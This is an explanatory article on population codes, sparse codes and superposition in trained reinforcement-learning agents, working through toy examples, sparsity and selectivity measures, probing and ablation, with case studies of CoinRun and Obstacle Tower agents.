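# Population codes and sparse codes in trained agents, and what each means for reading their decisions

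## What are a population code and a sparse code in an agent's network?

A neural network represents facts about its input through the activity of many simple computing elements. In a population code, many elements together represent a fact, and no single element is enough. In a sparse code, only a small share of the elements is active for any one input, and at the extreme, one element represents one fact. Neuroscientists developed both ideas to describe brains, and researchers who study artificial networks adopted them. A trained agent is a program that has learned to choose actions based on the rewards they bring. Anyone who wants to know why an agent jumped has to find the relevant fact in its network, and where to look depends on which type of code the network uses.

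### One agent, from picture to action

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game in which the player dodges enemies, saws and lava to collect a coin at the end of the level. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on it for about two billion time steps, using a network small enough to describe in full. At each step the network receives one colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels. It has no memory of earlier pictures, so the game shows the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity as the shades of two small squares in the top left corner.

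The picture passes through a series of layers made of units, or artificial neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activity below it and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The number it passes on is its activation. Because this rule produces exact zeros, we can count the active units. A unit that stays at zero for every input tested is called a dead unit.

The first five layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position of the image. Each filter, called a channel, produces a map of activations with one unit for each position. The first layer has 16 channels and the other four have 32 each. The next two layers have 256 and 512 units, and every unit receives input from the whole layer below. Engineers call these layers "dense", which describes their connections and not how many of their units are active. The last layer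 has ten outputs. Nine give the probabilities of the nine actions, and the tenth is the value function, the network's estimate of future reward from the present state. Since the only reward in CoinRun is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value is in effect the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take.

A policy network turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. This agent's network also computes its value function from the same layers. Training adjusted the weights until the agent collected the reward. Nobody assigned a unit to coins or saws, and many different internal codes could have worked.

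### The range of codes

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, order codes by the average fraction of units that are active at a time. Local codes are at the low end. Each unit in a local code helps represent at most one item, though several units may represent the same item. Dense codes are at the high end, with about half the units active, and the whole pattern identifies the item. If more than half are active, swapping "on" and "off" brings the fraction below a half without losing information. Sparse codes fall between local and dense codes. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, a study of model neurons for visual motion, places the same three kinds of code on a scale from 0 for dense to 1 for local.

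To compare the two codes, suppose a toy layer has four units, each either on (1) or off (0), and the game is always in one of four states.

| State | Local code | Population code | Units to add in the population code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1000 | 1100 | 1 and 2 |
| Enemy | 0100 | 0011 | 3 and 4 |
| Gap | 0010 | 1010 | 1 and 3 |
| Clear path | 0001 | 0101 | 2 and 4 |

The local code is easy to read because unit 1 is on if and only if there is a coin. In the population code, every unit fires for two states. Unit 1 fires for a coin or a gap, unit 2 for a coin or a clear path, unit 3 for an enemy or a gap, and unit 4 for an enemy or a clear path. An observer who watches only unit 1 can rule out two states but can't tell which of the other two is present. The sum of units 1 and 2, however, is 2 for a coin, 1 for a gap or a clear path, and 0 for an enemy, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out only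 the coin. The pairs in the last column identify the other states in the same way.

A single unit in the next layer can perform this readout with weights of 1 from units 1 and 2, weights of 0 from the others, and a constant of −1.5. Its sum is then 0.5 for a coin and negative for everything else, and the negative sums become zero. The network therefore needs very little computation to read the population code, but reading it is harder for an observer, who has to discover which two units to add.

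A direction is a weighted combination of units, treated as one axis of the layer's activity. The coin's direction is (1, 1, 0, 0) in the population code and (1, 0, 0, 0) in the local one. A fact is localised when its direction is made up of only one unit or very few.

### Four meanings of "sparse"

People apply the word "sparse" to at least four properties, and a network can have one of them without the others.

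A sparse code can mean that few units are active for a given input. It can also mean that each unit is active for few inputs, which is better called selectivity. For on-off units, the average fraction of units active per input equals the average fraction of inputs that activate each unit, because both count the active entries in the same table of units against inputs. But a layer can have a low average and still lack one of the two properties. In an example adapted from Foldiak and Endres, a hundred units copy one another exactly and fire in one frame out of a hundred. Each unit is highly selective, but all hundred are active whenever any of them is. In a different layer, the same three units might fire for every frame while the other 97 never fire. Only 3% of that layer is ever active, but none of its units helps distinguish one frame from another.

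A layer can be sparse without localising a feature in a single unit. Suppose that five units in a hundred are active in each frame, and that a coin is present exactly when units 7 and 12 fire together, though each also fires separately for other things. The layer is sparse, but neither unit alone identifies the coin. Conversely, a layer could have one unit dedicated to the coin and still not be sparse, because its other units are active half the time.

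Finally, "sparse" can describe a network's weights, meaning that most of its connections are zero. Sparse weights do not by themselves produce sparse activity, as Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018) show in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks on Puddle World, a small navigation task, and chose five states. For each pair of states, they counted how many of the 256 units in the last hidden layer were active in both. The average was 54.0 in an ordinary network, 8.8 in a network trained for sparse activity, and 142.5 in a network with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Five states in one task cannot establish how sparse weights affect activity in general.

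### Origins in neuroscience

The best-known population code comes from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, described how 475 cells could jointly determine the direction of a reaching movement. Each cell fired fastest for movements in its own preferred direction. It also fired for other directions, at a rate that fell off roughly with the cosine of the angle:

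dᵢ(M) = bᵢ + kᵢ cos θᵢ

Here dᵢ(M) is the firing rate of cell i during movement M, bᵢ its baseline, kᵢ the strength of its tuning, and θᵢ the angle between the movement and the preferred direction Cᵢ. To read out the movement, one lets each cell contribute a vector along its preferred direction, as long as its change from baseline, and adds the vectors:

P(M) = Σᵢ (dᵢ(M) − bᵢ) Cᵢ

The sum P(M) is the population vector. For example, three cells might have equal tuning and preferred directions in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°. The first cell responds identically to movements at +40° and −40°, so its response alone doesn't distinguish left from right. For a movement at 0°, the three cells' changes from baseline are 1, −½ and −½, and their contributions add up to a vector of length 1.5 that points at 0°. The sum also points in the direction of movement at every other angle, because evenly spread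 preferred directions cancel each other's sideways errors. If the preferred directions cluster, the simple sum tilts towards the cluster.

The extreme local code is known as the "grandmother cell", a name that comes from a fictional story Jerry Lettvin, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told his students around 1969. In the story, a surgeon cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells", then moved on to grandmother cells. The name stuck, though almost nobody held the view it described. Decades later, recordings from patients turned up a cell that fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and seemed to be a real example. But as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, the same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Finding something that excites a cell, or a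 unit in an agent's network, does not establish that nothing else does.

Sparse coding grew out of the study of vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a model reconstruct natural images accurately while keeping its activity sparse. The elements it learned resembled the receptive fields of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports very sparse activity there in awake macaques, with 0.5 per cent of cells reaching half their maximal response. Yet those few cells jointly carried enough information to tell complex images apart. A code can therefore be both sparse and a population code, and the two kinds contrast sharply only at the extremes. It is less certain that the cortex is sparse because it optimises for sparseness. Berkes, White and Fiser,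 in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, call the direct evidence inconclusive, mostly because there is no reference value against which to judge a measured sparseness. Their own data from ferrets and rats went against the prediction of a sparse coding model.

### Why either code can be efficient

With N on-off units, a local code can represent N items, while a code that uses patterns of active units can represent up to 2ᴺ. The gain is large even when only a few units are active at a time. In a layer of 256 units, like the one in the CoinRun network, a local code can represent 256 items, but there are about 8.8 billion patterns with exactly five units on.

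That count assumes that the layer represents one item at a time, but game frames rarely contain only one. If a coin and an enemy appear together, all four units in the toy population code switch on. A gap and a clear path would produce the same 1111, so the threshold readout signals all four states at once. The local code gives 1100, which can only mean a coin and an enemy. The population code still works for some combinations, such as a coin with a gap, which gives 1110 and lets the pair sums identify those two states and no others. The readout fails when the items present together switch on every unit in an absent item's pattern, and this becomes rarer as the code gets sparser.

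A population code needs spare units to be robust; spreading a fact across several units is not enough. Population codes have a reputation for robustness, and Foldiak and Endres list tolerance of failing units among the possible benefits of dense codes. But in the toy layer, switching off unit 1, which researchers call ablation, does more damage to the population code than to the local code. The local code loses only its coin readout, while the population code loses two readouts because the coin and the gap both depended on unit 1. The three remaining units in the population code still produce four different patterns, which a new readout could separate, but the existing readouts for the coin and the gap fail. With more units, the damage would be smaller. If a hundred units each contributed a hundredth of the evidence for a coin, losing one would hardly matter.

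Learning causes another kind of interference. In a network like the CoinRun agent's, the value is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and an update changes the weights of the active units. Suppose all the weights in the toy layer start at zero, and one good experience with a coin raises each active unit's weight by 1. In the local code, only the coin's value changes. In the population code, the coin's value rises by 2, and the values of a gap and a clear path each rise by 1 because each shares a unit with the coin. The increase may be useful generalisation for the clear path, but it is a mistake for the gap, and the mistake can spread because many agents compute the targets for their next update from their own current estimates. Liu and colleagues offer this as the reason sparse representations helped in their experiments.

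*Learning sparse representations in reinforcement learning* (2019) describes how Richard Sutton responded in 1996 to a negative result about reinforcement learners. He fixed a network's hidden layer by hand so that only a small fraction of its units was active for any location, and the agent then learned the task. But a purely local code, which separates situations completely, carries nothing over from one situation to a similar one. Which code is efficient depends on how many facts the agent needs, how often they occur together, and how much it should generalize between situations, but these factors don't settle in advance what an agent will learn.

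### Mixed selectivity and superposition

Each unit in the toy population code fires for two largely unrelated states. This is called mixed selectivity, and a unit that shows it is also called polysemantic. Hilton and colleagues found a real case in the third convolutional layer of the CoinRun agent. One direction there responds strongly both to coins and to a white horizontal velocity square, which means that the agent is moving right at full speed. The direction is a weighted combination of channels, though the directions their method found tended to lie close to single channels.

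The agent could tell the two responses apart by their position, because the velocity squares are always in the top left corner and coins never appear in the left half of the picture. A channel close to this direction would be ambiguous as a whole, but most of its units would not be, because each unit is tied to one position. Whether a network has mixed selectivity can therefore depend on whether one examines channels or units.

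Mixed selectivity can come from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. (A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a coin.) *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses that the two ideas are distinct, and mixed selectivity can occur without superposition. Suppose two units represent a coin as (2, 1) and an enemy as (1, 2). Both units respond to both things, but twice the first activation minus the second is 3 for a coin and 0 for an enemy, and twice the second minus the first is 0 for a coin and 3 for an enemy. There are as many units as features, and both features can be recovered exactly from any mixture of the two. The selectivity is mixed only because the feature directions don't line up with the individual units.

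When there are more features than units, the features cannot be recovered exactly for every input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by storing red, green and blue in two units, using the same three directions as for the imaginary motor cells (0°, 120° and 240°). A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, is stored at the same point as a pale salmon, with red at 1 and green and blue at two thirds. If at most two of the three colours can be present, each mixture has its own point.

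The readout measures how far the activity points along each direction, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. With a constant of zero, red alone at full strength gives measurements of 1, −½ and −½, so only red survives. Red and green together give ½, ½ and −1, so both survive at reduced strength. With all three colours, the activity cancels to zero. Errors caused by overlapping directions are called interference, and the scheme works as long as few features are present at once. For suitable sets of directions in a layer of d units, the number of simultaneous features that can be recovered in every case grows with the square root of d. If recovery need only be very probable, the number can grow almost in proportion to d.

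Networks can learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the model represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. On this account, rare features are the most likely to be stored in superposition because they are seldom active at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions that overlap less with others.

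An opposite pressure keeps some features on single units. Layers like those of the CoinRun agent set negative sums to zero separately for each unit, which distinguishes the units' axes from other directions and can encourage features to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and they stress that having one doesn't guarantee that features will line up with it.

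In *Toy Models of Superposition*, "sparse" describes features that are rarely present, though the units that store them may be active most of the time. The same layer can therefore be a dense population code when described by its units and a sparse code when described by its features. This makes it reasonable to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set. That agents' networks also work this way is a hope rather than a finding. The paper's models were small networks trained on synthetic data, none of them chose actions for a reward, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

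## How can you tell which code an agent uses?

To find out which code a layer uses, a researcher runs the agent and records the layer's activations in a table, with a row for each of many states and a column for each unit, then computes statistics from it. No single statistic separates a population code from a sparse, localised one, and different statistics can support opposite conclusions about the same agent. Some count inactive units, some describe what one unit responds to, and some measure how many units or dimensions a fact takes up. The toy codes have only four units and four states, so a reader can calculate all of these statistics by hand, assuming that the four states occur equally often.

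### Counting inactive units

The most direct measure is the share of zeros in the table. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, define sparsity as the share of inactive units, averaged over states:

Sparsity = (1 / dN) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(φᵢⱼ = 0)

Here N is the number of states, d the number of units and φᵢⱼ the activation of unit j in state i. The term 1(φᵢⱼ = 0) equals 1 if that activation is zero and 0 otherwise. The local code has 12 zeros among its 16 entries, which gives 0.75, and the population code has 8, which gives 0.50.

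Adding a fifth, dead unit to the population code gives the table 12 zeros in 20 entries and raises the measure to 0.60, though the next layer receives the same information as before. With four dead units, the measure reaches 0.75 and no longer distinguishes the population code from the local one. Wang and colleagues mention the usual condition that every feature be active for some inputs, but their formula doesn't enforce it.

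This behaviour is not specific to one formula. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) lists six properties that a sparsity measure should have. One of them, "Babies", requires that adding a zero increase sparsity. Of the fifteen measures the paper compares, only the Gini index, originally used to measure inequality of wealth, has all six. For each state of the toy codes, the Gini index gives the same value as the share of zeros (0.75, 0.50 and 0.60). The "Babies" requirement makes sense for comparing signals, but in an agent's network a dead unit may be a by-product of training that has nothing to do with how the remaining units represent the game.

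Such by-products are common. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the share of inactive units rose steadily as they trained DQN, an agent that learns a value for each action, on Atari games. A rise in sparsity during training may therefore reflect only an increase in inactive units.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out units that were never active in their sample. (Their "instance sparsity" is the percentage of active units, so a low value means a sparse code.) Their overlap count also avoids it, because units that are never active don't affect the count. The average overlap between two states is 0 in the local code and 0.67 in the population code, where four of the six pairs of states share one unit.

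### What counts as inactive

Wang and colleagues count an activation as zero if it is within 10⁻¹⁰ of zero. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) suggests 10⁻⁵, and *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses 10⁻⁴ for one task and 10⁻⁷ for another. The threshold can determine the result for units with smooth or noisy outputs, but it hardly matters for units that output exact zeros. Raising it never lowers the measured sparsity.

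The result of applying an absolute threshold also depends on the scale of a unit's activations, which can change without affecting behaviour. If you multiply a rectified unit's incoming weights and its constant by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function. But the unit's activations are a hundred times larger, so a threshold of 0.01 may classify the unit differently.

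Applying the threshold to a unit's average activation causes a more serious confusion. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on four Atari games and called a unit active if its mean activation exceeded 0.01. A unit that fires at 0.5 in only one frame out of a hundred has a mean of 0.005, so it counts as inactive, yet it might be the agent's only coin detector. The number of units that pass this test can also exceed the number active at any one time. Every unit in the toy local code would pass, although only one fires in each state.

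Sokar and colleagues divide each unit's mean absolute activation by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the ratio is at most τ. This corrects for the layer's overall scale, but it can still group units that rarely fire with units that never fire. If the layer's average is 0.2, a unit with an activation of 1 in one frame out of a hundred and 0 in the rest has a ratio of 0.05, so it counts as dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025. They preferred 0.1 because their method of resetting dormant units produced better agents at that threshold, which is a good reason to use it in training but not to use it to describe an agent's code.

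### Graded activity

Real activations vary in strength, and the Treves–Rolls measure uses that variation instead of a threshold. For n activations r₁, …, rₙ, it compares the square of the mean with the mean of the squares:

a = (Σ rᵢ / n)² / (Σ rᵢ² / n)

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

For on-off units, a is the fraction that is active. The second line rescales a so that S is 0 when all the activations are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses the formula to compute lifetime sparseness from one unit's activations across many states, and population sparseness from all the units' activations in one state. Lifetime sparseness measures selectivity. Both measures are 1 for the local code and 2/3 for the population code. Adding a dead unit to the population code raises its population sparseness to 0.75.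 The dead unit's lifetime sparseness is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

Readers have to check which measure of sparseness a paper reports. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* reports *a*, which is low when the code is sparse, while *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports *S*, a percentage that is high when the code is sparse.

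*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) uses a constructed counterexample from neuroscience to show that weak background activity can dominate the result. In a simpler example, a unit responds at 1 in one frame out of a hundred and is silent in the rest, which gives it a lifetime sparseness of 1. With a background of 0.01 in the other 99 frames, its sparseness is still 0.97, but with a background of 0.1 it drops to 0.41, even though a threshold would still clearly separate the same frame from the rest. Either background would reduce the share of zeros from 0.99 to 0.

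### What a single unit responds to

Lifetime sparseness shows that a unit responds to few states without showing which ones. A selectivity index needs labels. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed a unit's mean activation for each class of image and compared the highest mean with the average of the others:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

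The index is 1 for a unit that fires for only one class and 0 for a unit that fires equally for all classes. Every unit in the toy local code scores 1. In the population code, unit 1 has a mean of 1 for the coin. It also fires for the gap, so its mean over the other three states is 1/3 and its index is 0.5. The other units also score 0.5.

An agent's frames don't come with class labels, so the researcher has to choose them, and the index depends on that choice. Suppose the agent jumps both for coins and for gaps. If we label the frames "jump" and "don't jump", unit 1 of the population code scores 1, so a unit that seemed to have mixed selectivity responds to only one class.

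A unit with a low index can still carry a lot of information. Identifying one of four equally likely states takes 2 bits. Unit 1 of the local code supplies 0.81 bits on average, because it is usually off, which leaves three possible states. Unit 1 of the population code supplies a full bit, because it always halves the number of possible states. In image classifiers, Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made channels less selective but increased the information they carried about the class.

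Researchers can directly measure how much information each unit carries about the task. For recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning, *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) estimated the mutual information between each unit's activity and the task variables, then compared it with the values from 10,000 copies of the data with the time order shuffled. This comparison helps avoid mistaking chance associations for selectivity, but it doesn't distinguish units that respond to one thing from units that respond to several.

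Another kind of index uses only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, so it misses weaker responses. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) builds such an index from the class labels of a unit's top images and links high values to a localist code.

### How many dimensions, and how many units

The participation ratio measures how many directions the layer's activity varies in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the activity's principal axes, then

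PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. If the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal, the ratio is smaller than the number of them. For example, eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.1 give a ratio of about 2.2, because the weak third axis adds little.

The participation ratio measures dimension rather than how widely a fact is spread over units, so a sparser code can have a higher ratio. In the toy example, the local code is sparser than the population code. Its four states lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the covariance matrix has three eigenvalues of ¼ and one of 0, and the participation ratio is 3. In the population code, the states lie at the corners of a square, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the ratio is 2.

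Norton's Breakout agents show the same dissociation between the number of active units and the participation ratio. Agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights used 17 to 25 active units, with a ratio of about 10 to 14. Agents trained throughout used 51, with a ratio of about 3.6. The ratios come from the output of the second fully connected layer, while the count of 17 to 25 comes from the first, so this isn't a clean comparison within one layer. The ratio also depends on the amount of data, and Norton found that estimates from 30 episodes could be off by as much as 5.

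To find out how many units encode a fact, researchers can limit the number of units a probe uses. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on language models' activations and allowed each to use at most k units. High accuracy at k = 1 means one unit is enough to read the fact, while accuracy that climbs slowly as k grows means the fact is spread across units.

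For the toy local code, a probe for the coin is perfect at k = 1. For the population code, the best simple rule at k = 1 is "coin if unit 1 is on", which is correct in three states out of four. Answering "no coin" every time is correct just as often, so Gurnee and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "coin" answers that are right) with recall (the share of coins it finds). The unit 1 rule has a precision of ½, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 2/3, while always answering "no coin" has a recall of 0. At k = 2, the probe for the population code is perfect too.

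A probe limited to two units succeeds only if the search picks the right pair. Unit 4 is on exactly when unit 1 is off, so adding it to unit 1 gives no new information. But all four units differ equally, by 2/3, between their mean for the coin and their mean for the other states, so a method that ranks units one at a time by this difference might well pick units 1 and 4. Testing every subset avoids this mistake but soon becomes impossible as k grows. Gurnee and colleagues use an exact search for small k. For larger k, they train a probe, drop the units with the smallest weights and repeat. If a probe fails at a small k, this is weak evidence that the fact isn't localised unless the search can be trusted to find the right units.

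Frames without the fact also matter. If the coin is always at the end of the level, a unit that responds to the end of the level will look like a coin unit unless the data include frames of the end of the level with the coin removed.

| Measure | Local code | Population code | Population code plus a dead unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Population sparseness (S) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
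| Average overlap of two states | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Selectivity index of active units | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Participation ratio | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Units needed to read "coin" | 1 | 2 | 2 |

### Switching units off

These measures describe activity but don't show whether the network depends on it. Researchers can test this with ablation, in which they fix a unit's activation, usually at zero, and observe what changes in the agent's actions or score.

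In the toy layer, losing unit 1 disables two of the population code's readouts but only one of the local code's. Unit 4 is the mirror image of unit 1, so the population code has redundant information, but the readouts for the coin and the gap don't use unit 4. A code withstands damage only if it contains redundant evidence that the existing readout already uses. Suppose each unit in the population code has ten copies, each contributing a tenth of the original weight. The readout for the coin then sums to 2 against a threshold of 1.5, and each lost copy of unit 1 subtracts 0.1, so the readout survives the loss of four copies and fails at the fifth. With ten such copies of the coin unit and a threshold of 0.5, the local code also survives four losses and fails at the fifth. Robustness is therefore a sign of redundancy and doesn't show which of the two codes the layer uses.

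In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) zeroed blocks of neighbouring units in the policy networks of agents trained on three control tasks. The networks had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, removing 120 units from the first layer made no difference to the return. Meyes and colleagues suggest that these units either contributed nothing or duplicated what others represented, but block ablation alone can't distinguish the two. In some cases the return rose after units were removed. Each block was also a more or less arbitrary group, because the order of units in a fully connected layer is arbitrary.

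Testing for redundancy means removing units together, but *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) notes that the number of combinations quickly becomes prohibitive. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs and nearly 2.8 million triples. One alternative is to remove units cumulatively in random order, as Morcos and colleagues did, and plot performance against the number removed. Another is to choose the group by its activity. *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), which studied a simulated rat trained to move and forage, ranked units by how strongly their activity changed during a behaviour. Holding 64 units of the final policy layer at their mean values disrupted the simulated rat's spinning jump.

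The value at which a unit is fixed during ablation also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units in their image classifiers at their mean activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. They also found that selective units were no more important than others. Among channels in networks trained on a standard set of small images, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was −0.43. Selectivity could still be useful, however. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that other units may compensate for the loss of a selective one, and that ablating a trained network can't reveal whether it needed selective units to learn.

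Norton removed all the active units in a layer at once, and every Pong agent fell to −21, the lowest possible score. This was bound to happen in agents with all 64 units active, since silencing a whole layer disables any network. In agents with five or eleven active units, the result shows that the nearly silent units could not play the game on their own. It is more informative when combined with the opposite test, which keeps the active units and zeroes the rest. The same procedure showed that sparsity can be misleading in Freeway, where pressing "up" in every frame earns about 65 per cent of the best score. Some Freeway agents had only a few active units, and those units turned out not to matter.

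### Which states, and compared with what?

Whether a unit counts as dead depends on which states were tested. Wang and colleagues measured their agents on 1,000 transitions (single steps from one state to the next), which they collected with a random policy to cover the state space. That works in a small maze where every episode starts from a random position. In a platform game, a random player would seldom reach the coin, so a unit that responds to the coin would look dead. Meyes and colleagues instead recorded activations during the agent's own play, which shows the code in use but leaves out states that a skilled agent avoids.

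If the toy agent's play includes only coins and clear paths, units 2 and 3 of the local code never fire. Excluding them as dead lowers the share of zeros from 0.75 to 0.50. The population code loses unit 3, and its share falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Excluding dead units therefore makes the measure depend on which states are sampled. Both participation ratios also drop to 1, because two states always lie on a line. Comparing two agents on their own play compares two sets of states as well as two codes, so testing both on the same recorded frames or varying the conditions is safer. Norton varied the conditions for Breakout agents trained in a deterministic game. When the game sometimes repeated the previous action, their scores fell by 41 to 93 per cent, but the number of active units changed by at most four.

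A measured value also needs a baseline. In an untrained layer of rectified units, with random weights balanced around zero and no constants, each sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so about half the activations are zero before the agent has learned anything. The toy population code's value of 0.50 is no higher than that. The change from this baseline shows the effect of training, but whether the value rises or falls doesn't determine whether the final code is sparse. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, trained models of the visual cortex from different starting points. Sparseness rose in one case and fell in another, but the models ended at very similar levels.

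### Maps and axes

In convolutional layers, the researcher must decide what to count as a unit. Morcos and colleagues averaged each channel's map to a single number before computing selectivity. Suppose a channel has a map of 8 by 8 positions and is active only at the player's position in each frame. About 98 per cent of its position values are then inactive, but the channel's average shows activity in every frame. Averaging would also merge the CoinRun agent's responses to coins and to the velocity square, which occur at different positions. *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) offers an alternative that keeps the positions separate and measures how many channels share the activity at each one.

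The last choice is the set of axes. We can replace the four units of the local code with four weighted sums of their activities u₁ to u₄: ½(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄), ½(u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄), ½(u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄) and ½(u₁ − u₂ − u₃ + u₄). The coin becomes (½, ½, ½, ½), the enemy becomes (½, −½, ½, −½), and the other two states get similar patterns. This is a rotation, so the distances between states don't change, the participation ratio is still 3, and a probe with access to every unit does as well as before. But the share of zeros falls from 0.75 to 0, and no single unit identifies the coin any more.

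The share of zeros, the selectivity index, the restricted probe and single-unit ablation all depend on the units being the right axes. This is reasonable to assume just after a rectifier, where the units form a privileged basis. The residual stream of a language model, the running sum to which each layer adds its output, has no such basis, and Gurnee and colleagues see no reason to expect features to line up with its axes. Someone who applies these measures there, or to an agent's weighted sums before the rectifier, will find hardly any zeros, whatever the network has learned.

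## How many units are active at once in trained agents?

The most direct count comes from an agent that learned to explore a 3D maze without any reward from the game. Clay, König and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Concept Mapping*, recorded its last hidden layer over 8,400 frames and found that on average 8 of the 256 units were active in a frame. It is much less clear whether activity in other agents is as sparse, because other studies measured different layers in different ways, and some of the inactive units in agents' networks had stopped responding during training.

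### An agent with eight active units

The agent plays Obstacle Tower, a simulated building with randomly generated floors. Some doors lead to another room or to the next floor, and others open only with a key or after the agent solves a puzzle. Each run has a time limit, which the agent can extend by reaching a new floor or picking up a blue orb. At each step the network receives a colour picture of 168 by 168 pixels, which passes through two convolutional layers (16 and 32 channels) and two fully connected layers of 256 units. The agent then picks one of 54 combinations of walking, turning, moving the camera and jumping.

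Clay and colleagues removed the game's rewards and used curiosity instead. A second network predicts an encoding of the next picture from the present one and the chosen action. It also infers which action came between two successive encodings. The agent's reward is this network's errors on the two tasks, weighted 0.2 and 0.8. A familiar room produces small errors and therefore little reward, so the agent gets more reward by going through doors and reaching new floors. The agent learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that trains the action probabilities together with a value function.

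The 8 active units are about 3 per cent of the layer. The number ranged from 0 to 29 across frames, with a standard deviation of about 3.6. Which units were active also varied, since 91 per cent of the layer's units were active in at least one frame. The busiest unit was active in 55 per cent of frames, so some units were far from selective.

### Above average, not above zero

Clay and colleagues call a unit active when the absolute value of its activation exceeds that unit's own average. A unit with an activation of 1.0 in 3 of 100 frames and 0.1 in the other 97 has an average of 0.127, so it counts as active in 3 frames, although its output is never zero. The figure of 8 therefore counts units that respond more strongly than usual, and the share of exact zeros in the layer could be much lower than 97 per cent.

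Still, the definition does not produce sparsity by itself. A unit whose output varies symmetrically exceeds its average in about half of all frames. A rectified unit whose weighted sum follows a bell curve centred on zero does so in about 35 per cent of frames, so a layer of 256 such units would have about 88 active at a time. An average of 8 requires most units to stay near a low resting level and rise well above it only occasionally.

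The remaining 9 per cent of units, about 23, never exceeded their own averages. If those averages come from the same 8,400 frames, these units must have given the same output in every frame, since any variation would put at least one frame above the average. They count as dead for the purpose of reading the agent, because a constant output, even a nonzero one, can't distinguish one frame from another.

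### The same layers with different training

Clay and colleagues trained two other networks with the same layers as the agent up to the 256 units. An autoencoder learned to reproduce the picture from the 256 activations, and a classifier learned to name what the picture contained, such as a key or a particular kind of door. Both learned from frames that a trained agent had collected, presented in random order. Clay and colleagues describe the two networks' codes as "much more dense" than the agent's but give no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

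The architecture alone doesn't explain the agent's sparse code. The agent's code may be sparser than the autoencoder's because the agent can ignore whatever doesn't affect its next move, while the autoencoder has to reproduce 84,672 colour values. That doesn't explain why the agent's code was also sparser than the classifier's, since the classifier only outputs a short list of labels and could ignore even more. The agent also differed from both networks in that it produced actions and a value, its frames changed with its behaviour, and its reward shifted as the curiosity network improved. The experiment varied all of these at once, so it can't separate their effects.

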